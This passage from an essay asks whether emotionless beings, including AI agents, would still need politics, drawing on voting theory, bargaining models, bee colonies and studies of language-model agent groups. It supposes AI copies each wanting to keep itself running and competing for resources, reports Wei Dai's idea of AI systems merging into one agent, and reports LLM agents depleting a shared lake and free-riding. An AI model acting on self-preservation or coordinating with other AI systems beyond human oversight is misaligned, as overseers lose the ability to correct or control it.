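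Party loyalty can work in a similar way. In 1960, about one in twenty American Democrats and Republicans said they would be displeased if their child married someone from the other party. By 2010, about a third of Democrats and half of Republicans said they would be unhappy. In 2015 Shanto Iyengar and Sean Westwood asked people to award a scholarship to one of two school-leavers. About 80% of party supporters chose the applicant from their own party, and most did so even when the other applicant had better marks.

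Beings without pride or resentment would have no obvious reason to make their own group poorer just to beat another. They might also have fewer goals that are bound to clash. Only one person in a town can be the most admired, and taking revenge means harming someone, whereas everyone can be safe at once.

Rothert (2022), in *Emotional landscape of politics*, suspects that fear, anxiety and loathing lie behind populism. She also describes Frans de Waal's experiment with capuchin monkeys, in which a monkey happily works for slices of cucumber until she sees her neighbour getting grapes for the same task, then throws the cucumber back at the researcher. A monkey who cared only about food would have eaten it. Some of Rothert's neuroscience is doubtful, such as an estimate that the amygdala powers 95% of our reactions. But she also credits empathy and trust with holding groups together, which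 is a fair point against an emotionless society, since removing all emotion would remove those too.

Less hostility might also change politics less than one would expect, because people who like each other can still want different tax rates. David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Westwood reported in 2022 that they had made Americans feel warmer towards the other party, by roughly enough to reverse nearly three decades of growing dislike. They found no effect on how far people followed their party's policies or held their own representatives to account. The change was brief and some hostility remained, so we can't infer from this what a lifetime without hostility would do.

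### Would they agree about the facts?

There is a mathematical argument that rational beings would at least not disagree about facts. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same priors (the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence), and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those current probabilities are equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

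Two engineers, Ann and Bo, might both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a bridge is unsafe. Ann's test, which is right 90% of the time, indicates that the bridge is unsafe. Bo's independent test, which is right 80% of the time, indicates that it is safe. Ann now puts the chance that the bridge is unsafe at 90%, and Bo puts it at 20%. When they share these estimates, each can work out what the other's test found. Ann's evidence gives odds of 9 to 1 that the bridge is unsafe, and Bo's gives 1 to 4. Multiplying them gives 9 to 4, so both should end up at about 69%.

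Aumann's general proof is short:

1. Let $M$ be the smallest set of possibilities that Ann and Bo commonly know to contain the truth.
2. Ann's evidence divides $M$ into cells. She knows which cell the truth is in, but nothing more exact.
3. Her probability for the event has to be the same number, $q_1$, in every cell. Otherwise it wouldn't be common knowledge.
4. The probability of the event given $M$ is an average over the cells, so it is also $q_1$.
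5. By the same reasoning about Bo, the probability given $M$ is $q_2$.
6. They started with the same prior, which gives only one probability for the event given $M$. So $q_1 = q_2$.

In a passage reproduced by Econlib (2015), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson say that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. They think most people who keep disagreeing are not honestly seeking the truth, because each gives too much weight to their own judgement. If vanity is why they do this, beings without vanity would disagree less.

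Two agents with a common prior also would not have to talk for very long. In 2005 Scott Aaronson showed that they can probably get close to agreement with a number of short messages that depends on how close they want to be, not on how much they know.

But the theorem makes strong assumptions, and a lack of emotion doesn't guarantee them. The most important is that the beings share a prior. Suppose one being starts out 90% sure of a claim and another 10% sure, and both see a report that supports it, from a source that is right 80% of the time. They end up 97% and 31% sure, though neither has miscalculated. Ten independent reports like this would make both almost certain, but they may have to decide before then. Minds that evolved on different continents, or came from different designers, could easily have different priors.

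Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four further assumptions in Aumann's proof. The agents must commonly know

- which prior they share;
- that each of them updates it by the standard rule of probability;
- that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it;
- that each of them updates only on truths.

Lederman constructs cases in which weakening any one of these lets agents go on disagreeing even though each knows the other's probability. The agents share a prior and update correctly on truths, but this isn't common knowledge between them. So two perfectly rational beings could disagree because one wasn't sure how the other had reached its opinion.

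Agreeing about the facts would also not change their aims. Two doctors might agree exactly on how likely a drug is to cure a patient and how likely it is to make her deaf, yet disagree about whether she should take it.

### Three calm voters

Better motives wouldn't remove this sort of disagreement. Kavka (1995), in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, argued that even angels would need government because they could differ over what their principles meant or how to apply them. He was disagreeing with James Madison, who wrote that "If men were angels, no government would be necessary", and with the many Marxists who have expected the state to wither away once people changed. To the objection that angels would set up a system of arbitration and promise to obey it, Kavka replied that an angel who valued something else above keeping promises would break the promise when that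 value was at stake. If the arbitrator could use force, the angels would have a government. Even if they didn't need force, angels who accepted an arbitrator's ruling on a disagreement would already be engaged in politics.

An arbitrator could follow the majority, but sometimes there isn't one. Suppose three emotionless agents, X, Y and Z, can afford only one project.

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
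|---|---|---|---|
| X | Dam | Port | Telescope |
| Y | Port | Telescope | Dam |
| Z | Telescope | Dam | Port |

X and Z prefer the dam to the port, and X and Y prefer the port to the telescope. Y and Z prefer the telescope to the dam, although the first two majorities would lead one to expect the group to prefer the dam. Whatever the group chooses, two of its three members would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

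If the agents vote on two projects first and then put the winner against the third, the project that enters last always wins when everyone votes honestly. Each agent therefore has a reason to try to control the order of the votes. Agents can also have a reason to vote dishonestly without being angry at anyone. If the first vote is between the dam and the port, the dam wins and then loses to the telescope, which X likes least. X does better by voting for the port in the first round, even though it prefers the dam, because the port would then beat the telescope.

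With three voters, three options and every combination of rankings equally likely, such cycles turn up in only 12 of the 216 combinations. They become more common as the number of options grows. But majority voting isn't the only method with problems. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow published a proof about every possible way of combining members' rankings into a ranking for the group. His conditions, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them, are roughly these:

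- The procedure works for any combination of rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- There is no dictator whose preferences the group always follows.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow proved that with two or more members and at least three options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Majority voting can produce a cycle. Giving points for first, second and third place breaks the last condition.

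The theorem applies to any beings with rankings, with or without emotions. They can still reach decisions. X, Y and Z could draw lots or take turns. If they disagreed only about how much to spend on a dam, and each preferred amounts closer to its own ideal, the middle agent's ideal would beat every other amount in a majority vote. But a group that needs a procedure has to choose one, and its members may disagree about that too, because different procedures favour different members.

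### Why calm bargainers might fight

Voting at least leaves everyone alive. The political scientist James Fearon asked why rational leaders would ever go to war, given that war is expensive and they could agree to the likely result beforehand. In the model in Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, two sides want shares of a prize. Say the prize is worth 100, each side has an even chance of winning all of it, and fighting costs each side 10. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each of them. Any split that gives both sides more than 40 is better for both than fighting, so they can settle on anything between 40 and 60. In general, if side A wins with probability $p$ and the two sides' costs are $c_A$ and $c_B$, the shares for A that both prefer to war lie between

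$$100p - c_A \quad\text{and}\quad 100p + c_B.$$

A peaceful deal always exists in this range if the prize can be divided and neither side enjoys gambling. Fearon argues that rational sides can still fail to reach it in two main ways.

One is private information. Suppose A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and doesn't know whether war would cost B 10 or 30. If A demands 60, B will accept either way. If A demands 80, B will accept if its cost is 30 and fight if its cost is 10. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B's cost is 30, demanding 80 brings it 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64 on average, which is better than a certain 60. So even with correct arithmetic, A takes a 40% risk of a war that both sides would rather avoid.

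Asking B about its costs wouldn't help, because B would say they were low even if they were high. For the same reason, Aumann's theorem doesn't guarantee peace. It applies once the agents know each other's real opinions, and agents with conflicting aims have a reason to hide them. B can make its claim believable by doing something only a determined side would do, such as mobilising its troops, but that may start the war.

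Fearon's historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better military intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it simply announced its strength, and revealing its plan of attack would have ruined the plan. Many Russians also held the Japanese army in contempt, so emotion may have contributed to their mistake. Fearon treats emotional bias as a separate explanation for war, and his argument doesn't depend on such bias being rare.

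The other obstacle to a deal is a commitment problem, which a shift in power can create. Suppose the prize is worth 100 a year for three years, and a war decides who gets all the remaining years. The odds are even this year, but from next year A will win nine times out of ten. If B fights now, it expects half of 300, minus the 10 it loses by fighting, or 140. If it waits, A will later offer it only what it could get by fighting then, which is a tenth of 200, minus 10, or 10. Even if A gives B the whole prize this year, B gets only 110. So B attacks, although an even split every year would have given each side 150. B knows A's intentions, but A can't bind itself to be generous once it is strong. Powell (2006) finds large, rapid shifts in power behind several kinds of commitment problem that lead to war.

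A society whose members could prove how they would act later might avoid this second kind of war. They would still disagree over how to share the prize, because every split from 40 to 60 is better for both sides than fighting, but each extra point for A comes from B.

### Worthwhile trades that fail

Private information can also prevent worthwhile trades between two peaceful beings. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) studied a seller with one object and a single possible buyer, each of whom knows what the object is worth to itself but not to the other. They showed that, generally, no bargaining rules can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more. This result assumes that the ranges of possible values overlap, the values are independent, neither party will take part at an expected loss, and no outsider pays a subsidy.

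The reason is that the seller gains by pretending that the object is worth more to it than it is, and the buyer by pretending that it is worth less. Suppose that both values could be anything from 0 to 100 with equal probability. The best possible rules then produce a sale only if the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's. In one simple game that achieves this, both name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. A seller who values the object at $s$ does best to ask for $\tfrac{2}{3}s + 25$, and a buyer who values it at $b$ does best to offer $\tfrac{2}{3}b + 8\tfrac{1}{3}$. If the object is worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 52 and the buyer offers about 48, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have produced a gain of 20.

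In this example about 44% of the worthwhile trades fail, but they are the least valuable ones, so only about 16% of the possible gains are lost. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that the loss need never exceed half of the possible gains if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several proofs that the inefficiency disappears as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

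However, many political decisions can't rely on a large market. A town builds one bridge or none, and if residents pay according to how much they say they want it, they have a reason to understate their interest. The town can tax everyone and build the bridge anyway, but then it has to decide how much each person pays. Emotionless beings would still lie about what they wanted unless they could read each other's minds, which would also prevent the lying among beings with emotions.

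### Teams and copies

Politics could disappear in a group whose members wanted exactly the same outcomes. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of such groups, which they called teams. Radner (2018) defines a team as a group whose members have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information.

Two rescuers looking for a lost hiker, for example, gain nothing by misleading each other, so the reasons for lying in Fearon's model and in Myerson and Satterthwaite's don't arise. But if their radios fail, both may search the same valley. They can avoid this by agreeing beforehand that one will always go east and the other west, or that whoever finds a footprint will light a flare. A large team would need many rules like these, and probably managers, so it would have administration, but no member would have a reason to contest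 a good rule. The nearest thing to politics would be a disagreement between members who had different evidence and no time to share it.

Human organisations are rarely teams in this sense, because an employee usually wants a higher salary as well as a prosperous firm. Even insect colonies have some conflicts of interest.

Exact copies of one mind make a team only if their goal doesn't refer to themselves, as with curing malaria. If each copy wants above all to keep itself running, they have the same goal but want different outcomes, and they will compete for the last battery. This is so even though they start out meeting the conditions that Lederman thinks are hard to satisfy, since they have the same priors and each knows the other's from its own.

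Copies can also come to differ. Suppose two copies with the same memories spend a year apart, one in a mine and the other in a hospital. If their values change with what they learn, they may return with different priorities. They could prevent this by fixing their goals permanently, but then neither could correct a mistaken goal. They could also merge their memories every evening, which would help with differences in belief, but they would need a rule for combining any values that had changed.

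### Merging goals

Beings with different aims might become a team by combining those aims. In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on LessWrong, suggested that AI systems could probably coordinate much more easily than people, for example by merging into a single agent that combined their utility functions. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. If two systems built a successor with the combined function and handed over everything they controlled, that one agent would replace both, so they could no longer disagree.

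A theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 indicates what the combined function should look like. Suppose that each member chooses between gambles by expected utility, that the merged agent does too, and that it is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Harsanyi proved that the merged agent's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, apart from a constant:

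$$U = w_1 u_1 + w_2 u_2 + \dots + w_n u_n$$

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. To see how much depends on them, take two agents with 100 plots of land, one of which wants forest and the other farms. Suppose that each cares less about an extra plot the more it has, so that the value of $x$ plots is the logarithm of $x$. If the forest-lover has weight $w$, the merged agent maximises

$$w \ln x + (1-w)\ln(100-x),$$

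and the best choice is $x = 100w$. A weight of 0.6 means 60 plots of forest, and a weight of 0.4 means 40. Bargaining over the weight is therefore the same as bargaining over the land. If each agent could be sure of 40 plots without merging, neither would accept less, and they would be left to haggle over weights between 0.4 and 0.6. The stakes are even higher if every plot is worth the same to them. Then a weight of 0.51 is enough to turn all 100 plots into forest.

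The agents would also have to agree on units. Multiplying an agent's utility function by ten leaves its choices unchanged but makes the agent count for ten times as much in the sum. Arrow had this sort of difficulty in mind when he wrote that adding one person's utility to another's seemed to make no sense. The agents could adopt a convention, such as scoring each one's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1, but a different convention would favour different agents. And an agent whose mind the others couldn't inspect would have a reason to misreport what it wanted.

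Differences in belief make merging harder still, because Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, showed in 2017 that when they don't, a merged agent that serves both sides as well as possible, as each side judges it, will give more weight over time to the side that has predicted better. Suppose one side thinks there is an 80% chance of drought and the other 20%, and they start with equal weights. If the drought comes, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. Both sides can accept this in advance because each expects to be right, but they are in effect betting on which side will have more influence.

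Merging could therefore end politics, as long as the members could verify that the successor had the function they had agreed on. But the merger would itself require a final political bargain. The members would enter it with whatever power they already had, and anyone who arrived later would have had no say in it.

### Is it the shared aims or the missing emotion?

One way to test whether politics depends on emotions is to keep the emotions and give everyone the same goal. *Politics in an A.I. Society Without Humans*, a question on a web forum, describes robots that have outlived humanity. They have our emotions, friendships and family ties, but their makers programmed them to collaborate towards a common goal. The questioner asks why such robots would be interested in politics.

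| | Same aims and beliefs | Different aims or beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Emotions** | The forum's robots, if the goal settles every choice: no politics | Human societies: politics |
| **No emotions** | Radner's teams and fully merged agents: no politics | X, Y and Z, and Fearon's bargainers: politics |

Shared aims, rather than a lack of emotion, would remove the need for politics. Beings who want different things would still have agendas to control, information to hide and shares to haggle over, even if they had no emotions. Emotions alone wouldn't give beings who agree on everything a reason to vote.

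However, the forum's robots may not belong where the table puts them. A common goal such as exploring the universe doesn't determine which star to visit first. If two robots have friends on different damaged ships, each will probably want to rescue its friend's ship first. Emotions of this kind attach each member to particular individuals, so they tend to make the members' aims differ. This is the best reason to expect less conflict in an emotionless society, but it applies only if the members' aims are otherwise impartial, and a being without emotions can still want the last battery for itself.

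## What do insect colonies and groups of AI agents show?

Insect colonies are the usual example of an organised society without emotion. Wilson imagined intelligent insects with law and government, and in 1979 Freitas still thought that only vertebrates had emotions. If bees can divide up work and make joint decisions without feeling anything, perhaps much cleverer beings could too. A newer example is groups of AI agents, which are language models that can act and exchange messages. Either example supports the case for an emotionless society only if the group is a real society and its members are intelligent and lack emotions.

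### How a swarm chooses a nest

In spring, a honeybee colony that has outgrown its hive splits. The old queen leaves with about half the workers, and they settle in a cluster, usually on a nearby branch. They then choose a new home, such as a hollow tree, roughly as follows:

1. Several hundred scouts search the area. About a dozen of them find a suitable hole.
2. Each of these returns and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster, which tells other scouts where the site is. The better she judges the site to be, the more intensely she dances.
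3. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may dance for it themselves.
4. Scouts from one site butt their heads against bees that are dancing for another. A dancer who receives enough of these "stop signals" gives up.
5. When enough scouts have gathered at one site, scouts begin to make a piping sound in the cluster. The other bees warm up their flight muscles, and the swarm leaves.

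Seeley and Visscher (2003), in *Choosing a home*, tested whether scouts wait until all the dancers agree, as biologists used to think. They worked on Appledore Island in Maine, which has few trees and so few natural nest sites. They put two nest boxes 250 metres from each swarm, counted the bees at both, and recorded the dances and the piping. Piping started when about 10 to 15 or more bees were at one box, whether or not the dancers agreed. One swarm twice started piping while the dancing was almost evenly divided. Seeley and Visscher suggest that relying on a quorum balances speed and accuracy better than waiting for unanimity.

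In *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2011) gave two swarms a choice between identical boxes and marked each scout with pink or yellow paint according to the box she visited. While the swarms were deciding, dancers received 213 stop signals, or head-butts, from scouts that had visited the other box and only 24 from scouts that had visited the same box as the dancer. After the decision, scouts butted dancers for both boxes about equally, which probably helped bring the bees back to the cluster before it left.

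A simple model shows why the target of the signals matters. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* gives equations for any number of sites. For two equally good sites, the share of scouts committed to site 1 changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx_1}{dt} = \gamma u - \alpha x_1 + \rho u x_1 - \beta x_1 x_2.$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the shares committed to each site, and $u$ is the share that is uncommitted. Uncommitted scouts discover the site by themselves at rate $\gamma$ and join because of dances at rate $\rho$. Committed scouts lose interest at rate $\alpha$, and $\beta$ is the strength of stop signals from the other side. The equation for site 2 is the same with the labels swapped. Subtracting one from the other gives

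$$\frac{d(x_1 - x_2)}{dt} = (\rho u - \alpha)(x_1 - x_2),$$

so a small lead grows only if there are enough uncommitted scouts to recruit. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\rho = 1$. Without stop signals, the swarm settles with 42% of scouts on each side and 16% uncommitted. Since 0.16 is less than 0.2, any lead shrinks and the swarm is stuck. With $\beta = 1$, the balance point has 31% on each side and 38% uncommitted. Now any lead grows, and one site wins. If scouts also butted dancers for their own site just as often, the larger side would lose more bees to its own signals and the deadlock would return.

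Scientists often describe this in political terms. An essay in The Conversation lists "voting", "quorum" and "majority" as examples, and includes a caveat that using these words doesn't make the animals democratic. The scouts promote different sites but have the same interests. They will all live in the chosen nest with the same queen, so a scout gains nothing if her site beats a better one. A swarm choosing a nest is close to a team in Radner's sense, whose members want the same outcome but have different information.

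The members also don't need to be very intelligent. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* points out that most bees never visit any nest site, and most of those that do visit only one. So the swarm can reliably pick the best site even though few bees have compared two. The colony's skill is narrow, though, since the same procedure wouldn't help the bees invent a better hive.

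Seeley and colleagues compare the scouts to populations of neurons in a brain, which also accumulate evidence for different options and inhibit one another. If the comparison is good, a swarm is more like a single mind than a society of minds. A person's neurons presumably have no emotions of their own, but nobody takes this as evidence that people could live together without emotions.

### Why workers cooperate, and why they eat each other's eggs

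Worker bees spend their lives raising the queen's offspring and almost never have any of their own. Natural selection can favour this because relatives share genes. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out that a gene for helping a relative can spread when

$$rb > c,$$

where $c$ is what the helper loses in offspring, $b$ is what the relative gains, and $r$ is how closely they are related. With an $r$ of one half, the relative has to gain more than twice what the helper loses. The bee doesn't have to do this sum or love her sisters. Helpers simply leave more copies of the gene when the condition holds.

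But kinship doesn't remove every conflict. Female honeybees develop from fertilised eggs and males from unfertilised ones, so workers, which can't mate, can still have sons. Each worker is more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's. Her relatedness to other workers' sons depends on how many males the queen mated with, because workers with different fathers are only half-sisters.

| Males the queen mated with | Own sons | Queen's sons | Other workers' sons |
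|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so a worker spreads her genes best by laying eggs herself while stopping other workers from doing so.

Ratnieks and Visscher (1989), in *Worker policing in the honeybee*, tested whether workers do stop one another. Ratnieks's lecture *Male Production* describes the method. The researchers placed eggs laid by queens and eggs laid by workers in neighbouring cells of a comb, then put the comb in a different colony. An hour later, the bees there had removed many of the workers' eggs and left the queens' eggs alone. All 15 colonies discriminated in this way.

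The conflict continues in ordinary hives. In *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, Visscher (1996) used differences in an enzyme to estimate that workers lay about 7% of male eggs, although his data fit anything from 4% to 14%. Only about one worker in 10,000 lays these eggs. At the rate he measured, other workers remove half of them in under half an hour. About one adult male in a thousand is a worker's son. Visscher concludes that reproductive cooperation in the hive is "maintained by ongoing antagonistic interactions".

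Ratnieks also compares species. Workers police one another in all seven studied species where they are more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons, but in only seven of the 34 where they aren't. This is good evidence that relatedness matters, but relatedness can't easily explain the seven exceptions. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) describes another possible reason for policing, which is that a colony works more efficiently when its workers don't spend time laying eggs.

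Policing also seems to deter workers from laying eggs. Among nine species of wasp and the honeybee, fewer workers lay eggs in species where other workers destroy more of those eggs. This deterrence doesn't require the fear of punishment that Hobbes thought would make people keep the peace. If workers' eggs rarely produce sons, selection favours workers that don't lay.

So a large group can enforce a rule without a sovereign, a court or even an agreement. But a bee colony is a less useful model for intelligent beings who aren't related. The bees didn't negotiate the rule and can't change it. Kinship also means that workers benefit from enforcing it, which partly avoids the problem of who will take the trouble to punish. Unrelated villagers who share an irrigation channel don't have this built-in incentive.

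### Do bees have emotions?

In *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases* (2011), Bateson, Desire and colleagues tested honeybees for an emotional state, which people usually assume bees lack because they are insects. Researchers also use this kind of test on rats and dogs. It is based on the finding that anxious people tend to interpret ambiguous events as bad news. An animal can't report its interpretation, but researchers can observe how it responds to a signal halfway between one that means a reward and one that means something unpleasant.

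The researchers mixed two smells and taught honeybees that a 1:9 mixture came with sugar and a 9:1 mixture came with bitter quinine or, in one version, a weaker sugar solution. They then shook about half the bees for a minute, as a honey badger might when it digs into a hive, and tested all the bees with the two familiar mixtures and three in between. A bee that expects sugar extends its mouthparts. The 78 shaken bees did this as often as the 69 others for the 1:9 mixture, but less often for the 9:1 mixture and the one closest to it. In a separate group, shaking roughly halved the dopamine in the bees' blood and reduced serotonin.

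The result isn't quite the classic one, because the largest difference was in the response to the bad smell itself, which shouldn't have been ambiguous. Bateson and colleagues explain that the task was hard and some bees hadn't fully learned it. They don't claim that the bees felt anything, but they argue that it would be inconsistent to accept this kind of evidence of anxiety in a dog and reject it in a bee.

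In 2016 Cwyn Solvi, Luigi Baciadonna and Lars Chittka looked for a positive state in bumblebees. They trained 24 bees to expect, for example, sugar water under a blue sign on one side of an arena and plain water under a green sign on the other. Just before the test, half the bees got an unexpected drop of stronger sugar water. These bees were faster than the others to enter a chamber under a sign halfway between the two in colour and position. The two groups did not clearly differ in how quickly they entered chambers under two other signs, which were closer to the originals.

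A second experiment tested whether the effect carried over to a different situation. A device squeezed each bee for three seconds to imitate a crab spider's ambush. Bees that had just had the surprise sugar went back to foraging sooner. A drug that blocks dopamine removed both effects.

In *Do Insects Have Emotions?*, Baracchi, Lihoreau and Giurfa (2017) offered a simpler explanation, that the sugar increased the bees' appetite and so made them readier to try a doubtful flower. Solvi's team had checked whether the sugar just made bees more active and found no change in flight speed. Baracchi and colleagues replied that the arena was probably too small to reveal a difference, and that the sugar-fed bees did have warmer bodies, which is a sign of motivation to forage. The role of dopamine also puzzled them, because earlier work on honeybees had linked sugar rewards to octopamine, a different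 chemical.

The objection about appetite applies to any test where an animal either approaches or holds back, because a less motivated animal will hold back more. Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024), in *Physically stressed bees expect less reward*, therefore made bumblebees choose between two chambers. A bee learned, for example, that a blue screen meant a strong sugar solution on the left and a green screen meant a weaker one on the right. The researchers then shook 16 bees, trapped another 16 with a soft robotic arm, and left 16 alone. When the screen showed a colour in between, the stressed bees were less likely than the bees left alone to go to the side where they had found the stronger solution. A bee with no appetite might not choose at all, but it would have no reason to prefer the side with the weaker solution. The experimenters knew which bees they had stressed, so the result would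 be more convincing if it were repeated by someone who didn't know.

The bees' "optimism" may come from a change in how they respond to signals they have learned. Animals that have learned to tell a rewarded signal from an unrewarded one often respond most to a signal slightly beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this peak shift. In *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves*, bees given a surprise reward responded more to an ambiguous signal but less to a new one, which suggests that the reward had weakened their peak shift. When the researchers changed the training to eliminate peak shift, bees given the surprise reward no longer differed from the others. This is a good explanation of how the bees' choices changed, but it doesn't rule out an emotion, because the surprise reward still had to alter something in the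 bee that affected how it judged other signals.

*The exploration of consciousness in insects*, a review, objects that explaining the results by motivation only replaces one mental state with another. That goes a little too far, since hunger is a mental state but isn't usually called an emotion. Under a functional definition, though, what the state does matters more than its label. In these experiments, a brief event changed how bees judged unrelated signals minutes later, and in bumblebees a treat also changed how they recovered from an attack. Baciadonna and colleagues use some of these same features to distinguish emotions from reflexes. The review also notes that researchers have tried this kind of test on only three invertebrates, all bees or flies, so the results are weak evidence about ants or termites.

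A beehive therefore isn't a safe example of a society without emotions, but it isn't evidence that societies need emotions either. The experimenters tested single bees away from their colonies, and the results don't suggest that a scout has to be anxious or cheerful to choose a nest.

### Language models that agree on a name

Groups of AI agents are more relevant to the argument than insect colonies, because a language model can do far more than a bee. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), published in *Science Advances* in 2025, reports the most careful experiment. It tested whether agents could arrive at a shared convention, like shaking hands, without anyone organising it.

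The experiments usually used 24 agents, all copies of the same model. At each step, the program picked two at random and asked each to choose a "name" from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the results of its last five games, but nobody told it that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter by about round 15, while the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

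When the choice was between Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 kept their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. Once one letter is slightly more common, it produces more matches, so more agents keep it.

The groups also had preferences that single agents didn't show at first. An agent with no memory chose Q or M about equally often, yet groups tended to settle on M. The difference came from how agents responded to a mixed record. An agent that had played M when its partner played Q, and then Q when its partner played M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. A tester who examined only an agent's first choice would have missed this bias.

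Finally, Ashery and colleagues let a group settle on one letter, then added agents that always used the other. Once there were enough of these, everyone switched. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%. Among the models, it ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% (a majority), depending on the model and on which letter the group already used.

These results show that a group can form a convention without a leader or a plan. They don't show that forming one takes intelligence, because a simple mathematical model of agents that remember and copy names produces much the same curve. That model is better evidence for an emotionless society than the language models are, because its agents clearly have no emotions. But forming a convention is only the easy part of social life. Both players gain by matching, as drivers do by keeping to the same side of the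 road, so no agent has a reason to break the convention.

### Sharing a lake

When agents share a resource that can run out, each has a reason to take too much. The best-known test of this is GovSim, published by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues in 2024. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the lake is full again the next month. If each takes 15, only 25 remain and grow to 50, and a second attempt to catch that much would empty the lake. The agents can talk between catches.

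Most of the 15 models that Piatti's team tested ruined the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. The researchers found that conversation was essential for cooperation, and that the weaker models failed largely because they didn't work out how their catches would later affect the group. Agents did much better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone fished as they did. This prompt resembles Kant's test for principles, although it may have worked just by making the agents calculate the consequences.

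Two studies from 2025 found that models that reason for longer tended to cooperate less, which suggests that poor foresight is not the whole problem. Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado gave models 100 points each and let them either keep the points or put them into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and shared out equally. With four players, everyone ends up with 200 points if all contribute, but a player gets back only 50 points from their own contribution of 100. An ordinary model contributed 96% of the time, and a reasoning model 20%. David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models play a similar game over many rounds, in which they could join a group whose members could punish free-riders. Some ordinary models kept up a high level of cooperation, while OpenAI's reasoning models of the time did poorly.

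Li and Shirado's single-round result is no surprise, because Gauthier's straightforward maximiser would also keep the points. The repeated-game result is harder to reconcile with the idea that intelligent beings will cooperate because they can see that it benefits them. In experiments by Proto and colleagues, groups of more intelligent people did learn to cooperate when they played repeatedly. But all these models are now old, and how much a model contributes may depend mainly on how its developers trained it. The ordinary models' contributions aren't evidence of kindness either, since their training text contains plenty of people praising those who share.

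### A social network for agents

Moltbook is a much larger and less controlled example. It is a discussion site like Reddit, opened in late January 2026, where only AI agents are supposed to post. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces the site's homepage, which listed more than 2.8 million agents, about 17,900 communities, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. That is roughly one post for every two registered agents, so a large share must never have started a discussion.

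According to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), one research team found that the top 10% of posts on the site received 96.64% of all upvotes, a much greater inequality than in human social and economic systems. Other teams found patterns of activity and popularity similar to those in human online communities.

The figure is about posts, so it doesn't show that some agents had become influential. An agent that wrote one popular post might never have written another. Votes can also be unequal without any agent influencing another's opinions. If a site shows popular posts first, more agents see them and vote for them. And if many agents run on the same few models, they may like the same things because copies of a model tend to respond alike.

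This makes it hard to recognise a norm on Moltbook too. Thousands of agents might greet newcomers politely because their training made them polite. To show that politeness was a norm of the site, researchers would need evidence that agents changed their behaviour after others objected, and that the change lasted. The origin of the site's main institutions is clearer. People built in votes, topic-based communities and a reputation score called karma, and the agents used them.

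It is also unclear how much of the activity on Moltbook was the agents' own. The agents mostly worked elsewhere as personal assistants or coding tools, and their owners could tell them what to post, although *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users "in the interaction loop". The agents identified themselves with API keys, which work like passwords for programs. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a security report, "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control", on a leak of millions of these keys. Anyone with an agent's key can post under its name, so the name on a post doesn't prove that an agent wrote it.

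The naming game is better evidence that agents can coordinate without anyone organising them, because the researchers controlled what each agent saw and no person could play in its place.

### What the agents get from people

Groups of language models, like single ones, aren't a clean test of whether emotions are necessary, because they learned from human writing and may have emotion representations. That writing also includes arguments about overfishing, rules for internet forums and game theory. Agents that agree to limit their catch are really cooperating, but they may be following advice they have read rather than inventing the solution themselves.

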